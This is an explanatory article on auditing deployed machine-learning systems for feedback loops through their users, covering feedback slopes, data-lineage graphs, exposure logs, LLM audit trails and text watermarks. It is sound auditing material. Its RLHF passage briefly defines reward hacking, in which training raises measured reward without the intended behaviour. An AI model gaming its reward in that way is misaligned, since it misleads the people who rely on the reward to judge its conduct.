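# Auditing deployed machine learning systems for feedback loops through their users

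## What a feedback loop through users is, and what an audit must show

A machine learning model turns data into predictions, rankings or text by applying patterns from past examples. When a company deploys a model, people react to its outputs by, for example, clicking on the first search result, watching the video at the top of the feed, or giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down. The company usually records these reactions. If they change the model's later inputs, or the data engineers use to train the next version, the system has a feedback loop through its users. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a pair of coupled systems, in which the AI system's outputs are inputs to each user and the users' behaviour is input to the AI system.

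Such a loop is not a fault in itself. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated recommender whose first measurements understated one group's interest in a video. The loop removed the error because fresh clicks kept correcting the estimate. A loop becomes a problem when the system's owners mistake an effect of their own model for a fact about their users. An auditor therefore wants to know whether a given system has a loop, where it runs and how strong it is.

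### One loop, link by link

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives a "caricatured" but complete example of a feedback loop. A search engine wants a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) to decide whether a search result is "newsy", meaning relevant to people who want to read the news. The classifier learns from historical data that newsy results tend to have a high click-through rate, the share of people shown a result who click on it. The search engine then starts to feature results with high newsiness scores. Featured results attract more clicks, which raise their scores, so the search engine features them even more, although they have not become any newsier.

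The table splits this into links. A feature (fifth row) is a quantity the model takes as input, and a label is the answer it is trained to give.

| Link | In the newsy example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The classifier gives a result a high score | The score never leaves the test environment |
| Exposure | The search engine features the result | The page layout ignores the score |
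| Behaviour | More people click on it | People click at the same rate wherever it stands |
| Log | The search engine records the clicks | The system discards clicks on featured results |
| Feature or label | The result's click-through rate goes up | Engineers correct the rate for position on the page |
| Next prediction or model | The classifier scores the result higher | The classifier does not use click-through rate |

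The loop exists only if every link holds, so the auditor has to check each one. Showing on a chart that scores and clicks rise together does not establish any of the links.

### Direct and hidden loops

Engineers could sketch the newsy loop on a whiteboard, but they could not sketch many others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and other engineers at Google, distinguishes direct loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. For instance, an advertising model that chooses which ads to show collects clicks only on those ads. The theoretically correct remedy is a bandit algorithm, which tries uncertain options to learn about them, but Sculley and colleagues warn that bandits do not necessarily scale to the number of choices in a real system. They suggest adding some randomisation instead, or isolating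 part of the data from the model's influence.

In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. For example, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them. Improving the first changes what people click on. The second adapts to the new clicks, and its new choices change the clicks that the first one collects. The two systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues also mention two investment firms, where a change in one firm's stock-prediction model may alter how the other firm's model bids and buys.

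*Machine Learning* (2016), a blog post about an earlier paper on the same engineering problems, describes a smaller case. On a news site, one system predicts the click-through rate of headlines and a separate module sets their type size. If the font module starts to use click-through rate as an input, bigger headlines attract more clicks, which lead to even bigger headlines. The font module is what Sculley and colleagues call an undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. They expect such consumers wherever there are no access controls, because engineers on a deadline take the most convenient signal.

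It makes sense for an auditor to use "hidden" a little more broadly, to include any loop that the owners have not recorded or do not know about, often because it crosses teams, products or the open web. The people who drew the diagram can also miss a direct loop if it builds up over months in a model that is rarely updated.

### The feature path and the retraining path

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops into five types by which part of the process a model's decisions alter. For search, advertising and chatbots, the important distinction is between loops that change a model's inputs and loops that change its training data.

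On the feature path, users' behaviour changes the inputs of a fixed model. The newsy classifier's weights stay the same while the click-through rate it takes as input rises. Pagan and colleagues call this a feature loop and give watch time as an example. How long a person spends on some kind of content depends on how often the recommender has suggested it, so recorded watch time reflects past suggestions even if the person's interests haven't changed.

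On the retraining path, behaviour changes the data engineers use to train the next model. The model's decisions can determine which examples enter the data, which Pagan and colleagues call an ML model loop. A hiring algorithm, for example, yields information only about the skills of candidates who got the job. In an outcome loop, the decisions change the outcome that gets recorded. If a lender charges more to a borrower the model rates as risky, the higher rate makes default more likely. Retraining creates a loop only if the new data depend on the model's decisions.

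A sampling loop, another of the five types, complicates both paths because it removes people from the data. Speech recognition works less well for non-native speakers, so some of them give up on it, and the recordings come increasingly from native speakers. The product's logs may then look healthy because the users who gave up are no longer in them.

The two paths need separate tests. Suppose an auditor slightly changes the score of one search result and checks that result's score the next day, with the model unchanged. This can reveal a feature path, but not what will happen when engineers train next month's model on this month's clicks. Training also combines the data from every item into one set of weights, so an effect that enters through training spreads over all items, and an item-by-item comparison can miss it. An auditor who trains two models on different data and runs both on the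 same frozen inputs can detect an effect through training but will miss the feature path, because frozen inputs can't change in response to users.

Chatbots have both the retraining path and the feature path. Retraining can include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses written by people or earlier models. It can also include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate responses, engineers train a second model to predict those judgements, and the chatbot is then trained to produce responses that this second model, called the reward model or preference model, scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward without producing what the reward was meant to measure. A user's thumbs-up can become a label for the reward model, and an answer that a user has edited and kept can become an SFT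 example. On the feature path, a user who pastes a chatbot's answer into the next prompt changes the model's input without changing its weights.

### The feedback slope

Wager and colleagues define feedback as the gap between two predictions: the one the model actually makes, and the one it would have made had it never published its earlier predictions and so never affected its surroundings. Nobody can observe the second. In the simplest version, the gap is proportional to the last published prediction:

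next prediction = baseline + β × present prediction

The baseline is the prediction without feedback. The feedback slope, β, is how much the next prediction changes when the current one increases by one unit. In a linear model, β is the effect of the published prediction on the features, multiplied by the model's weights on those features. Users can react strongly and still cause no feedback through this path if the model gives no weight to the features they change.

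If the baseline stays at 100 and β is 0.5, the predictions run 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on towards 200. In general, the resting point is the prediction p that produces itself again in the next round, so p = baseline + βp, which gives p = baseline/(1 − β). The predictions always converge to this value when the baseline is constant and β is between 0 and 1.

| β | Where predictions settle | Rounds to complete 90% of the rise |
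|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 × baseline | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 × baseline | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 × baseline | 22 |
| 1 or more | They do not settle | – |

Small errors in β matter a great deal near the top of the range, where going from 0.8 to 0.9 turns a fivefold rise into a tenfold one. Strong loops also take longest to reach their full size. At 0.9, the first round brings only a tenth of the eventual increase, so a short test that reports the increase and not the slope will badly understate the loop. The slope also needs a time step, since 0.2 per day and 0.2 per monthly retraining describe very different loops.

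At a β of 1, each round adds another full baseline, and above 1, each addition is larger than the last. In real systems this growth eventually stops, because a probability cannot exceed one and a page has a limited number of prominent slots. Pagan and colleagues note that saturation can stabilise an amplifying loop. The straight line is therefore best read as describing small changes around the present state. Wager and colleagues extend their method to curves and sudden jumps.

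A negative slope means that a high prediction lowers the next one. When the slope β is between −1 and 0, the predictions swing above and below a resting point lower than the baseline, and eventually settle there. With β at −0.5, that point is two-thirds of the baseline. At −1 the swings never die out, and below −1 they widen. The sign of the slope depends on what people do with a prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A high predicted risk of readmission can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission, while a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. Self-negating loops, like the first, are easy to misread. In an example from *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026), a forecast of a stockout leads to early restocking, the shortage never comes,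 and the sales record looks just like that of a product with steady demand.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that the same algebra holds on the retraining path. The average outcome, such as the time people spend watching a video, is the sum of a stable part, which reflects the video's quality, and β times the platform's deployed prediction. If engineers retrain on those outcomes by least squares, the new model equals the stable part plus β times the old model. Repeated retraining converges to the stable part divided by 1 − β if β lies between −1 and 1, and at exactly 1 no stable point exists. Training settings can change the range of β for which retraining converges. If engineers add a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, retraining converges whenever the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can make even a very strong loop converge.

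Hardt also lets the slope β differ between items, which matters for ranking systems because feedback can then change the order of the items. An item with a baseline of 10 and a β of 0.5 settles at 20, while one with a baseline of 12 and a β of 0.2 settles at 15, so the item with the lower baseline ends up ranked higher. If β were the same for all items, every score would rise by the same factor and the order would stay the same. An average slope for the whole system therefore would not reveal the change in order.

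### Drift and one-off bias

In Hardt's model, an auditor could calculate β from three successive models by comparing the second change with the first. The calculation fails if the part assumed to be stable is also changing, as it usually is in a live system, because the differences between models then combine feedback with other causes.

Concept drift is change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs and outcomes. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, separate performative drift, which a model's own predictions cause, from intrinsic drift, which has other sources, such as an election that raises interest in the news. A system can have both at once, and ordinary drift detectors cannot tell them apart. Identifying the cause of a shift is a general problem. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a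 Causal Perspective*, describe a treatment that goes mostly to the sickest patients, who are also the least likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the association between treatment and recovery can shift even though the treatment's effect has not changed.

A drift alarm is only a reason to start looking for a loop. Gower-Winter and colleagues had to interfere with the system to detect performative drift. Their method overrides predictions in an alternating pattern and tests whether the later data change in response.

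A single round of biased training is not a loop either. If the raters behind a reward model favour long answers, the next chatbot will be wordy. That is a defect, but it will reinforce itself only if wordy answers change what later raters prefer or what later users write. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) separates the two cases in a setting without users, where a language model trains on generated text. In one condition, a frozen model generates all the text for a separate learner, so learning cannot alter the later text. In the closed loop, the model generates a passage, trains on it, and generates the next passage with its updated weights. Harm in the frozen-model condition shows that generated text can be poor training data even without a loop.

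### The standard of proof

To confirm a loop, an auditor has to show that each link exists, show that the model's output causes the change in its later inputs or training data, and estimate how large that change is.

An auditor can establish the links mostly from records. The auditor needs an exposure log, which records what the system showed to whom, where, from which model version and with what probability. Data lineage, a record of the datasets, jobs and models behind each dataset, covers the later part of the path. Xie and colleagues want forecasting systems to store the forecast, the rule that used it, the action and the outcome together. They note that such a record shows that an intervention took place but can't identify its effect, because it doesn't contain what would have happened otherwise.

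The auditor also cannot rely on a different study for each link in the loop. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, reviewed research on a loop in which engagement changes recommendations, recommendations change beliefs, and beliefs change engagement. They thought each of the three effects likely exists in some form, often a small one. But one study used bots to watch partisan videos and counted the partisan recommendations that followed, while another measured how cable news shifts votes, and these results cannot be combined to demonstrate the loop because they measure different things. Stray and colleagues ask for one consistent set of measures across the whole loop, with causal evidence for every step.

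Randomisation gives the best evidence of causation. Wager and colleagues point out that today's and tomorrow's predictions almost always correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. They therefore add small random changes to live predictions and check whether those changes affect later ones. Engineers can also use a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users or share of traffic that they don't expose to a model or a change.

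A field experiment on a large short-video platform comes close to meeting the full standard. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign of short videos in which celebrities encouraged people to rest. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the videos' ranking scores for a randomly assigned group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and its overall use by 2.18 per cent. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

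Random assignment provides strong evidence that the campaign caused the rise, and platform logs allowed the researchers to follow exposure and the later mix of content. The evidence that the recommender then updated on the new behaviour is weaker. Luo and colleagues infer that it did because the effects outlasted the boost and because of which categories and users changed. They are probably right, but users who had acquired a taste for celebrity videos, or a fixed model working from longer viewing histories, could produce some of the same patterns. The percentages also measure the effect of only one campaign, so they don't provide the slope needed to work out where the loop would settle.

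An auditor who finds no feedback loop should also report a size, which is the largest slope β that the test could have missed. If the test cannot rule out a β of 0.2, it cannot rule out a loop that raises predictions by 25 per cent.

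## Mapping the path from outputs back to training data

An auditor's first task is to draw the system as a graph. The nodes are datasets, jobs (programs that read and write data), models, and product surfaces such as a results page. An arrow runs from each node to whatever uses its output. If the system has a feedback loop through its users, a complete graph will contain a cycle, a path of arrows that returns to its starting node. The graph also shows which datasets to measure in later tests and how long to wait for an effect.

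### Searching for cycles

At a hypothetical search company, a ranker orders the results, a results page displays them and a click log records what people click. Another team turns the click log into a popularity table every night. The advertising team trains a model on that table once a week, and the model's predictions determine how much of the page the ads take up. More ads push the ordinary results down, which changes what people click.

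| Arrow | What carries the effect | Where the auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker → results page | A call to the ranking service | Records of service calls |
| Results page → click log | People choose among the results they see | In no job's records; the auditor adds it |
| Click log → popularity table | A nightly query | The text of the query |
| Popularity table → ad model | A weekly training job | The job's configuration file |
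| Ad model → page layout | Predicted clicks on ads | Records of service calls |
| Page layout → click log | People click differently on a rearranged page | In no job's records; the auditor adds it |

A search from the click log finds a cycle through the popularity table, the ad model and the page layout, then back to the click log. The ranker feeds this cycle but is not on it. If the ranking team also trains on the click log, a new arrow creates a shorter cycle through the ranker and the results page. Both cycles pass through the click log, so the ad model and the ranker can now influence each other, although neither team uses the other's output. An auditor who asked only the ranking team would hear about the shorter cycle and miss the one through the ad model.

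In a large graph, a program can start by finding the strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where every node can reach every other by following the arrows. Every cycle lies inside one of these groups, and standard algorithms find them in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows. Listing every cycle is often impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the group, so it makes more sense to start with the shortest cycles through the model under audit. This search can be feasible even in a very large graph. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) describes a graph at Meta with billions of arrows, which engineers keep in memory to trace paths quickly.

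The auditor should also label each arrow with its delay. In the example, a click can take up to a day to enter the popularity table, and the ad model's next training run can be up to a week after that, so the click can take about eight days to affect the layout. A four-day experiment could end before the loop completes once.

Some lineage records can't show a cycle even when a feedback loop exists. *ML Metadata*, TensorFlow's guide to an open-source library for recording machine learning pipelines, describes displaying a pipeline's history as a directed acyclic graph, a graph without cycles. Each node is one particular dataset, training run or model, and this week's model can't have influenced last week's clicks. A loop therefore appears as a chain in which one week's clicks lead to a model, which leads to the next week's clicks. Before searching for cycles, the auditor has to merge all versions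 of the click log into one node, and do the same for every other table and model.

Merging also produces cycles that don't involve users. For instance, a job that reads yesterday's totals and adds today's to the same table will appear as a cycle. The auditor can filter these out by keeping only the cycles that pass through a person. The remaining cycles are still only candidates, since a path can exist and have almost no effect.

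### How lineage tools find the arrows

Meta (2025) reports that tracing data across its systems with hand-drawn diagrams and spreadsheets did not scale to billions of lines of changing code. Lineage tools automate much of this work. Engineers can have each job declare what it reads and writes, a parser can extract this from query text, or software can observe the data as the job runs.

ML Metadata relies largely on engineers to declare inputs and outputs. It stores artifacts (such as datasets and models), executions (such as training runs) and the events that link them. An auditor can trace a model back to everything recorded upstream of it, or find every model recorded as using a given dataset. In the example code from TensorFlow's guide, the engineer registers the training data as a declared input and the model as a declared output. If the training code also reads a table that nobody declared,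 the record will not link that table to the model.

DataHub, a data catalogue, can extract lineage from queries in SQL, the standard database language. DataHub's *SQL Lineage* explains that its parser needs a list of each table's columns to trace where the columns in a query came from. DataHub puts the parser's accuracy at 97 to 99 per cent, but mapping a feedback loop requires every link in it to be correct. If that accuracy applied independently to each query, the parser would get a path through five queries entirely right between 86 and 95 per cent of the time.

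OpenLineage, an open standard that many data tools can use, mainly collects observations of running jobs. In OpenLineage's *Object Model*, a job is a defined piece of work, a run is one execution of it, and a dataset is usually a table or a directory of files. Tools typically send an event when a run starts or finishes, and the event can list the run's inputs and outputs. The standard also accepts declarations, and the scheduling tool Airflow has had public functions for sending them since May 2026, according to Apache Airflow's *apache-airflow-providers-openlineage Changelog*.

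Meta's engineers trace data flows by analysing code without running it. This finds possible flows, including some in code that never runs, so they also sample live web requests and compare the data that came in with the data that went out. If someone enters "Buddhist" as their religion and a log receives the same word, the match is strong evidence of a flow. If a list of two religions becomes the number 2, the values no longer match, and the flow goes to human reviewers as a low-confidence candidate. These candidates matter to a loop auditor because systems often turn clicks into counts or rates before a model uses them.

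Meta analyses logged queries and job settings in its data warehouse, and reads training configurations to connect tables and features to models. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes how it extends this mapping to language models. Meta records which checkpoint (saved version of a model) a product calls, along with the inputs and outputs, and links warehouse tables to training jobs and the checkpoints they produce. These records cover much of the retraining path for a chatbot.

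Meta built the system to protect private data, however, so its maps can omit tables that a feedback loop auditor needs. Developers tracing religion data, for example, exclude tables that don't contain any, along with everything downstream of them. This makes sense for privacy, but a popularity table containing only anonymous totals can still be part of a feedback loop. An auditor who uses a privacy map should therefore check what its developers excluded.

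Building such a map also takes a lot of preparation. Meta spent several years listing its data assets, describing their structure and labelling their contents. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) describes correct classification as the base of the whole system, because classification errors affect everything built on top of it.

### Grain and accuracy

Lineage can connect tables, columns or individual rows. At the level of tables, a job that reads the click log to count visitors looks the same as one that trains a model on the clicks. Column-level lineage, which OpenLineage, DataHub and Meta's system all support, can separate them by showing which fields each job used. Row-level lineage matters when an auditor wants to know whether a particular answer or click reached a training set. OpenLineage can record which time partition of a table a run read, but this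 only narrows the search to, say, one day's data. Engineers have to put identifiers in the data itself to follow individual records.

Tools can also draw arrows for data flows that don't exist. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* gives the example of a job that reads customers and orders and writes a separate summary of each. A tool that connects every input to every output will draw four arrows, although only two are real, and the extra arrows can create false loops in a cycle search. The release notes for OpenLineage *1.53.0* (1 September 2026) list a new way to record the exact connections.

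Missing arrows are more dangerous, because they can break a cycle and an auditor may then conclude that no loop exists. The same release fixed several cases where the SQL parser missed tables mentioned only in a subquery, a query nested inside another. In July 2026 OpenLineage fixed a fault that could omit a table from the listed outputs when Spark, a data-processing engine, appended rows to it. Appending is a common way to build logs and training sets. An earlier fault produced malformed storage addresses and silently dropped all lineage events, according to NewReleases' *github OpenLineage/OpenLineage 1.47.0*, a copy of the release notes.

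An upgrade doesn't restore the events that an older version missed, so the auditor should ask which version was running during the period under study. The auditor should then pick several paths that engineers know to exist and check that the graph contains them. If the graph is missing two out of ten known paths, a search that finds no cycles is weak evidence that none exist.

Replacing a lineage tool can break the record as well. ML Metadata is still in use. Google's *ML Metadata* offers version 1.21.0 for recent versions of Python, and Kubeflow's *ML Metadata*, a documentation page from March 2026, still describes it as the metadata store for Kubeflow's pipeline system. But Red Hat has removed the ML Metadata server from its model registry, and Kubeflow's developers plan to replace ML Metadata with their own database in version 3.0 of their pipelines. *feat(backend): Replace MLMD with KFP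 Server APIs* (HumairAK, 2025) proposed the code change and left the migration of existing records for later work. An auditor who needs several years of lineage should export the old records before such a change.

### The arrow through the user

None of these tools automatically records the step where a feedback loop passes through a user. OpenLineage's core model has jobs, runs and datasets, but no users. A web server can record that it sent a page and later received a click, and Meta's tools can follow the click from there. But the click enters the lineage graph as new data, because it was produced by a person who looked at the page and decided what to do, not by a job.

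OpenLineage's *1.52.0* (2026) describes new links from tables to "exposures" in dbt, a tool for transforming data. An exposure is something like a dashboard or notebook that uses a table. These links extend the graph further towards people, but it still doesn't record whether a particular person saw a particular item.

In the search example, leaving out the two arrows through users would remove every cycle. The click log would have arrows going out but none coming in, so it would look like independent evidence of what people want.

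The auditor therefore has to add these arrows by hand. DataHub lets people edit lineage manually or send it through a programming interface. OpenLineage can record a direct connection between two jobs when no tracked dataset lies between them, so an auditor could declare one from the job that serves the results page to the job that logs clicks. Such an arrow is worth labelling as an assumption, since a later reader might otherwise take it for something the software observed. It also helps to note who sees the output, which reactions the company records and how soon they arrive.

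A good way to find paths missing from the map is to ask what the contributors to each dataset that appears to come from outside had seen beforehand. Users whose clicks were logged had seen a page. People who rated a chatbot had seen its answers, and perhaps those of a second AI system that they used for help. People who wrote text on the web may have seen anything published with a chatbot's assistance. The company's records don't cover this last path, so tracing it may require marks in the outputs, such as watermarks or canaries, that engineers can recognise when the text returns.

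### What an exposure log needs to contain

The hand-drawn arrow shows only that people could have reacted to an output. To study whether they did, the auditor needs the exposure log, and each field missing from the log limits that study in a different way.

| Field | What the auditor can't determine without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which model produced the output, if several were running at once |
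| Items shown, including those nobody clicked | Whether people ignored an item or never had the chance to see it |
| Position | Whether an item attracted clicks by its content or by its place on the page |
| Probability of being shown | How to correct for the model's preference for some items over others |
| Experiment arm | Whether two groups of users differed because another team was testing something on one of them |
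| Later use in training | Whether a recorded reaction ever reached another model |

When the system displays an item, it should save the probability it had of displaying that item. Recalculating the probability months later would require the same model, candidates and information about the user, and at least one of these will probably have changed. Audits of search and advertising can use the saved probability to give more weight to rarely shown items, but only if those items had some chance of appearing. If the ranker always shows the same ten results, an auditor cannot calculate from the log how people would have reacted to the eleventh.

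If a company asks users to choose between two chatbot answers, the log should record which one appeared first, as some people may favour the first answer because of its position. The log should also record the instructions and settings used to generate each answer, since a company can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its weights.

The system can assign a random identifier each time it shows an output, attach it to any click, rating or edit that follows, and have each training job save the identifiers it used. Every output needs an identifier because nobody knows when it is shown whether a user's reaction will later become training data. If 3,000 of the 200,000 examples in a training set carry identifiers from the previous chatbot's answers, the auditor knows that at least 1.5 per cent of the set came from that chatbot through its users. The true share could be higher, because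 people also copy text without its identifier. A small share can still have a large effect, especially if engineers give those examples extra weight.

Aggregation makes this harder because one row in the popularity table may combine thousands of clicks, which no single identifier can describe. If the raw log still exists, the auditor can rebuild the table without the clicks that followed a given model's outputs and see how much the totals change. The difference measures how many clicks followed those outputs, but not how many the model caused, since some people would have clicked on the same items anyway.

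### Where the map breaks

A map based on what teams declare will miss any undeclared consumers of a model's output. Sculley and colleagues warn that these consumers are hard to detect unless engineers design the system to prevent them, for example by restricting access. They also recommend that engineers annotate data sources and features so that automated checks can trace every dependency.

Without such restrictions, an auditor can compare the list of declared consumers with records of who read the data. If the advertising team had started using the popularity table without telling anyone, the ad model's training job would appear in the table's access records once a week. A model retrained every quarter would appear only four times a year, so the records need to cover at least the longest interval between trainings. Shared accounts can make several teams look like a single reader, so the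 auditor should ask who uses each one.

Access records also can't show what happens to a copy. An analyst might download the click log, clean it on a laptop and upload the result under a new name. A training job that reads the new table then appears unconnected to the original log. An auditor can find likely copies by comparing columns, dates and row counts, but a heavily edited copy may match on none of them.

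A path can break even when nobody has copied the data, because two tools may record the same table under different names. OpenLineage derives a dataset's name from its location, but one tool may use the table's catalogue name while another uses the address of its files. The graph then contains two nodes for the same table. OpenLineage version 1.53.0 adds alternative names for some tables in Amazon's systems to deal with this. Auditors should merge such duplicates before searching for cycles.

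If a company deletes click records after 90 days but keeps its lineage records, the auditor may be able to prove that a model trained on clicks from January without being able to examine those clicks. The auditor would then know that the path exists but couldn't measure its strength. The auditor should ask about deletion schedules at the start, and ask the company to preserve the logs and model versions that later tests will need.

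Privacy rules can prevent an audit even when all the records exist. A full record of what someone saw, clicked and wrote is sensitive, and the person may have shared it for a purpose other than training or auditing. Meta's controls, for instance, allow a training job to start only if all its datasets are permitted for that purpose. Random exposure identifiers reduce the privacy risk because they can link an output to a training example without naming the user. A company can also join the records in a restricted environment and release only totals.

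An identifier that changes with every exposure protects users, but it also prevents an auditor from following one person over several weeks, which may be necessary to study a recommender that uses viewing history. Deletion requests can also distort the sample if the people who make them behave differently from those who don't. The auditor should report how many records failed to join, and whether the failures were concentrated in certain products or groups of users.

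### Audit trails for language models

Many of these gaps arise because companies keep their records for other purposes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single chronological record of a model's history, from its training data to its use and later updates. The record would include both technical events and human decisions, such as who approved a dataset or allowed an exception. If human feedback helped train the model, the record would also cover how the company collected that feedback, the resulting preference data and reward models, and the training runs that used them.

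Every event in the proposed trail has a time, a type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. It also has a hash, a short code calculated from the event's contents and the previous event's hash. If someone changes an old event, the hashes no longer match. But a person with full control of the file could recalculate them all, and checking the hashes can't uncover events that nobody logged. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services as stronger protection against tampering.

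The trail would help an auditor establish which model was running and what went into its training, but it isn't a complete exposure log. The common format has no dedicated fields for an item's position, its probability of being shown or the experiment arm, although a company could put these in the free-form "details" field. It also has no dedicated field for linking one answer to one later training example.

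Ojewale and colleagues use the example of NoteAssist, an imaginary assistant that drafts doctors' visit notes, to investigate missed follow-up care. Doctors can accept, edit or replace each draft. The notes could also create a feedback loop. If the vendor trained its next model on them, the training set would contain the old model's wording under the doctors' names. The audit trail would record the new dataset's origin as clinical notes. Unless someone had also recorded which notes began as the model's drafts, the auditor would not know how much of the text the model had written.

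To limit the sensitive text in the trail, the software can store hashes of requests and responses. An auditor could then check whether an exact response had reappeared in a training set, but couldn't trace a draft in which a doctor had corrected a single word, because changing even one character produces a different hash.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that records training runs, requests to a model, and human approvals. The library shows that engineers can add this record-keeping to common tools with little code. They did not use it to investigate a real incident, and both of their cases, NoteAssist and a bank's mortgage chatbot, are hypothetical. They leave field experiments and studies of how auditors would use the records to future work.

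## Marking outputs so that their return can be detected

A lineage graph can't track an output that someone copies out of the product. A chatbot's paragraph may end up on a web page, in a document that another user uploads, or in answers that a contractor submits as their own work. It can then enter a training set as if a person had written it. An auditor can look for such text by comparing incoming data with stored outputs. The company can also mark outputs before releasing them, using a statistical watermark (a hidden pattern in the choice of words) or canaries (distinctive items that should appear nowhere else).

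Google faced this problem in machine translation. It trained translation systems on web pages that appeared to be translations of one another, but software had translated many of those pages. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011) warned that a system trained on its own translations would reinforce its earlier errors. They searched the collected pages for code left by translation plug-ins. Among texts paired with English, pages with this code made up 50.6 per cent of the Tagalog content, 44.5 per cent of the Hindi and 41.9 per cent of the Galician. Because this search misses translations that people paste in by hand, the researchers proposed marking the translations themselves, so that Google could recognise them and leave them out of later training.

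### Matching against stored outputs

If a company keeps its outputs, an auditor can search new data for them. A single edit prevents an exact match of a whole output, so comparing short overlapping runs of words makes more sense. A 100-word answer contains 93 runs of eight words. If someone changes one word in the middle, eight of those runs change and the other 85 still match.

Some matches will not come from copied outputs, because people and chatbots both repeat quotations, legal boilerplate and standard code, and a chatbot may have copied the web page. The auditor should ignore matching passages that also occur in text from before the model's release, and check that the page appeared after the output.

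Matching against stored outputs provides more detail than the other methods because a stored output can have an exposure identifier. But the company must have kept the output, which may conflict with its deletion rules, and a thorough paraphrase leaves few runs of text to match.

### Testing a biased choice of words

A watermark removes the need to store every output. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed one that works on tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time. Treating each token as a word, the steps are:

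1. Before the model chooses a word, the software uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words. The preceding words usually affect the sorting, so a word can be green in one place and red in another.
2. The software raises the probability of the green words. If "big" is green and "large" is red, the model becomes more likely to write "big", but it can still write "large".
3. Later, someone with the key repeats the sorting for each position in a suspect text and counts the green words. They don't need the model.
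4. They calculate how often unmarked text would contain at least that many green words by chance.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each position, and marked text averages 65 per cent green words.

| Text tested | Green words | Chance of at least this many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 marked words | 13 | 13% |
| 100 marked words | 65 | 0.2% |
| 200 marked words | 130 | 0.001% |
| 100 marked words in a 1,000-word document | 515 | 18% |

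The last column is a p-value, not the probability that a person wrote the text. An auditor who tests a million unmarked documents and flags everything below 0.2 per cent will flag about 2,000 of them. The table also shows why short texts are hard to test and why a marked paragraph can go undetected in a long document. An auditor can pool many short answers from one contractor, but should count each repeated phrase only once, because repetitions have the same colours and add no new evidence.

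Venugopal and colleagues had used a similar test on whole sentences. Their system produced 100 candidate translations of each sentence, and a secret hash function turned each candidate into a random-looking string of 0s and 1s. The system favoured candidates with more 1s if they were nearly as good as its top choice. Google could then recognise its own translations by the excess of 1s across a document.

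This test recognised 85 per cent of the marked French text and over 90 per cent of the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. It wrongly flagged 1.8 to 5.6 per cent of unmarked text, depending on the language. Marking slightly lowered translation quality. Changing one word in a sentence scrambles its whole string, so Venugopal and colleagues also tried hashing runs of three to five words. They expected this to make the mark survive light editing but did not test whether it did. They found that it lowered recognition of French from 85 to 77 per cent.

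A false alarm rate of 5 per cent is tolerable in a filter, where it only means discarding some human text, but an auditor estimating how much text has returned needs to correct for it. If the test flags 20 per cent of a collection, catches 85 per cent of marked text and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, the marked share is (20 − 5)/(85 − 5), or about 19 per cent.

### Watermarks in current chatbots

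Many newer watermarks work without favouring a set of green words. A language model normally chooses among plausible next words at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Watermarking software can replace the random numbers used for this choice with ones calculated from a key and the preceding words. Averaged over these numbers, each word keeps its normal probability, but someone with the key can check whether the text fits the numbers unusually well. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta that works this way, and lists preventing a model from training on its own outputs among the uses of watermarking. TextSeal's detector also searches for marked stretches within a document, and in Meta's tests it still found them after tenfold dilution, the situation in the last row of the table.

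The European Union has required AI providers to mark generated content since 2 August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that future Claude models will use a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which changes only the source of randomness. Anthropic expects the mark to be weak in short texts, code, and factual passages where only one word is correct. It expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it.

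The mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it contains nothing about the user or the conversation. A translation by Claude has the mark even if a person wrote the original. An auditor will need a different key for each company's chatbot. The absence of a mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since much of what is already online came from models without watermarks.

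People may also remove the mark deliberately. In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, Han and Hashimoto (2026) note that paraphrasing with another language model can erase most of the signal, and that users who object to tracking have a reason to do this. They propose a watermark too weak to identify any single text but strong enough to estimate what share of a collection is marked.

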